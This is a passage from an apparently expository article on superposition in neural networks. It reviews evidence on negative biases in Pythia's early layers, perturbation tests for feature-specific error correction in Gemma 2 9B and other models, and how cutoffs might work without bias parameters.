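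Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar contrast between the two losses in 400 small networks. The mean squared crosstalk left by the best linear readout was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum with the fourth-power loss, and 19 to 32 times the minimum with squared error. In the widest networks trained with the fourth-power loss, which had 400 dimensions, for each feature some linear readout with a cutoff could still detect it reliably when about ten features were active. With squared error, this was not guaranteed for at least one feature.

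They also tested 40 weight matrices from language models, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders. Each matrix lists feature directions, and every matrix had more crosstalk than random directions would, by 0.6% to 20%. Autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised language model came within 0.7% of the minimum crosstalk. The excess therefore comes from what the language model has learned rather than from how autoencoders are trained. For some features, the excess also lowers the number of features that can be active before no bias works on every input, by 4 to 40 compared with random directions.

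### Negative biases in the early layers of Pythia

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give the clearest evidence of negative biases in language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They studied neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For every neuron, they multiplied the length of its input weight vector by its bias. The early layers had unusually large weights and large negative biases. From this and other evidence, they suggest that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

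Extending the pentagon to more features shows why superposition could lead to such values. Suppose 100 on/off features are spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, and only one is active at a time. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.998, so a neuron that responds to only one feature needs a cutoff just below 1. Subtracting the cutoff leaves only 0.002 of the signal, and restoring it to 1 requires a gain of about 507 and a bias of about −506. Gurnee and colleagues base their prediction on a similar construction, which fits any number of features into two dimensions.

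The restriction to one active feature at a time is realistic for the features studied. Early layers have to recognise phrases such as "social security", which mean something different from their separate words. Only one two-word phrase can end at the current token, so two such features never interfere by being active together. A language model also has to recognise far more phrases than it has neurons.

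Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to 21 such phrases but not to their separate words. They found many, but these neurons also responded to numerous unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. No cutoff on a single neuron could isolate "social security". The sum of three of them separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else, so a cutoff on the sum could work. The sum was more selective because each neuron responded to a different set of unrelated phrases.

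Features that appear spread over several neurons could have explanations other than superposition. They could be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons, or one apparent feature could be a combination of several simpler ones. Individual neurons predicted the phrases better than random combinations of neurons did, which is evidence against the first explanation. The second is harder to exclude, because a probe that needs several neurons might be combining simpler features such as "is living", "is female" and "plays soccer".

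The large negative biases could also have other causes. A neuron that detects "social security" needs a negative bias so that it doesn't activate when only one of the two words is present. This is true even if the network has a separate neuron and dimension for every phrase. Since early layers combine words into phrases, many of their neurons would need such a bias.

Pythia's activation function, the GELU, could also favour large weights and biases. The GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that doesn't set negative inputs exactly to zero. An input of −1 gives an output of −0.16, and an input of −3 gives −0.004. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same large number makes the GELU behave more like a ReLU without moving the cutoff. It also greatly increases the product of weight length and bias that Gurnee and colleagues measured. Finding the cutoff would require dividing the bias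 by the weight length instead.

Gurnee and colleagues think it unlikely that their findings are specific to Pythia, but they don't rule it out, since all seven models share a design and training data. The pattern is consistent with the theory of superposition, but it doesn't show that the biases are there to remove crosstalk. A more direct test would be to raise these biases and check whether the neurons then respond to features that overlap with their own.

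### Testing for error correction in language models

If a language model corrects errors between layers, small changes to its activation vector should have little effect on later layers. An earlier experiment on GPT-2 Small found such plateaus around activation vectors, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence for error correction. The plateaus could also occur because the model is insensitive to small changes of any kind. If the model corrects errors in superposition, it should also respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large mixture of several features, because a mixture looks more like crosstalk.

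In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction on six models, most extensively on Gemma 2 9B. They rotated the activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the effect exceeded a threshold. They then repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions and took the median effect over 30 text inputs.

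They derived most of their candidate feature directions from pairs of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Averaging the differences between the paired activation vectors gives a direction for gender. They built 33 directions this way, for 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages, and tested the 318 pairs of directions that overlapped by less than 0.1.

To summarise the results, they model the effect of a change with components v₁ and v₂ along two directions as a function of

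w₁·|v₁|ᵖ + w₂·|v₂|ᵖ

Here w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to the two directions, and p is an exponent fitted to the data, not the probability p used earlier. After adjusting for the two sensitivities, a mixture has the same effect as a pure change of the same size if p is 2, but has to be larger to have that effect if p is greater than 2. An equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure change. A perfect cutoff on each feature would make p infinite, because an equal mixture would have to be 41% larger to push either component over its cutoff.

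An exponent of 2 is too restrictive for superposition because the expression, summed over many features, is then sensitive to at most d independent directions. It therefore can't favour many more than d features over all their mixtures.

The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column converts each average exponent into the extra size an equal mixture needs.

| Directions | Average exponent | 95% confidence interval | Extra size needed |
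|---|---|---|---|
| From matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| From a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Found by maximising the effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random pairs of inputs | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | under 1% |
| Greatest variance in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | under 1% |

The median exponent for directions from matched prompts was 2.30. Differences between random pairs of inputs are the most demanding comparison, because they come from the same kind of activations but have no shared meaning. The exponent for matched prompts stayed above 2 in all six models, and when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layers, text source or measure of the effect. The exponent fell steadily towards 2 as they turned the directions away from the candidate features.

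The preference is consistent but far from the 41% of a perfect cutoff. Part of the gap may exist because the candidate directions probably only approximate the model's real features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this in a small network with known features. The network had 1,024 neurons and 4 to 16 times as many features, and its task was to remove noise from inputs with two active features. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions. For directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, the range found in language models.

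The small network has no biases, so an exponent above 2 doesn't imply that biases do the filtering. Its activation function, the cube of the hyperbolic tangent, is nearly flat around zero, so it suppresses small readings much more than large ones without a fixed cutoff. An input of 1 gives an output of 0.44, while an input of 0.1 gives 0.001.

A model might also treat feature directions differently for reasons other than error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus could be a learned robustness to small changes. The model might also move unusual activation vectors back towards typical ones, without handling features individually. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest exponent turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features. A high exponent is therefore not enough to identify a feature or the mechanism that protects it.

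### Cutoffs without bias parameters

Like many recent language models, the six models in this test have no bias parameters in their feed-forward layers. If these layers correct errors, something else must take the place of the bias.

One candidate is a component of the activation vector that stays the same on every input. Hänni and colleagues note that such a component is mathematically equivalent to a bias. If it has the value 10, a neuron with a weight of −0.03 on it receives a constant −0.3. With a larger component, a weight closer to zero gives the same bias.

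The earlier work on massive activations and sparse autoencoders found that some language models have a direction that accounts for a very large part of the activation vector. This direction may provide a cutoff, but that is conjecture. It would have to stay large and nearly constant on the tokens where the neurons read features, and those neurons would need negative weights on it. One test would be to remove only the neurons' weights on this direction and look for new false positives. Setting the activation along this direction to zero would be a less clean test, because it would also change how the model rescales the rest of the vector.

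Before each feed-forward layer, these language models normalise the activation vector, rescaling it to a roughly standard length, typically √d before learned scale factors. If the features have random directions of length one, the reading of an absent feature then has a standard deviation of about 1, however many features are active. A bias added after normalisation, as in Pythia, could therefore keep the cutoff at 2.5 standard deviations as the number of active features changes, which a fixed bias in the toy model can't do.

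A constant component would lack this advantage. Normalisation divides it by the same factor as the features, so its cutoff stays at the same activation strength even when the crosstalk changes. A component large enough to dominate the vector's length would also keep that factor nearly constant, so even a true bias would adapt much less. These conclusions assume random feature directions, and real features may overlap less evenly.

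Inhibition between features could also replace a bias. The network with 50 neurons learned small negative weights that silence unrelated neurons whenever an input is positive. In a language model, such inhibition would grow with the number and strength of active features, so it could adapt to the amount of crosstalk. The idea that language models use inhibition this way is again conjecture, because the evidence comes from a single layer trained with an unusual loss.

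The activation function itself may filter out some crosstalk. In the feed-forward layers of all six models, each neuron takes two readings of the activation vector, passes one through a smooth variant of the ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. Suppose both readings measure the same feature and the function is the SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the input. Two readings of 1 then give an output of 0.73, and two readings of 0.1 give 0.005. Crosstalk a tenth as strong as the signal would therefore produce an output about 140 times smaller, even without a bias. This would filter crosstalk only if the weights for the two readings often point towards the same feature, which the perturbation test doesn't measure.
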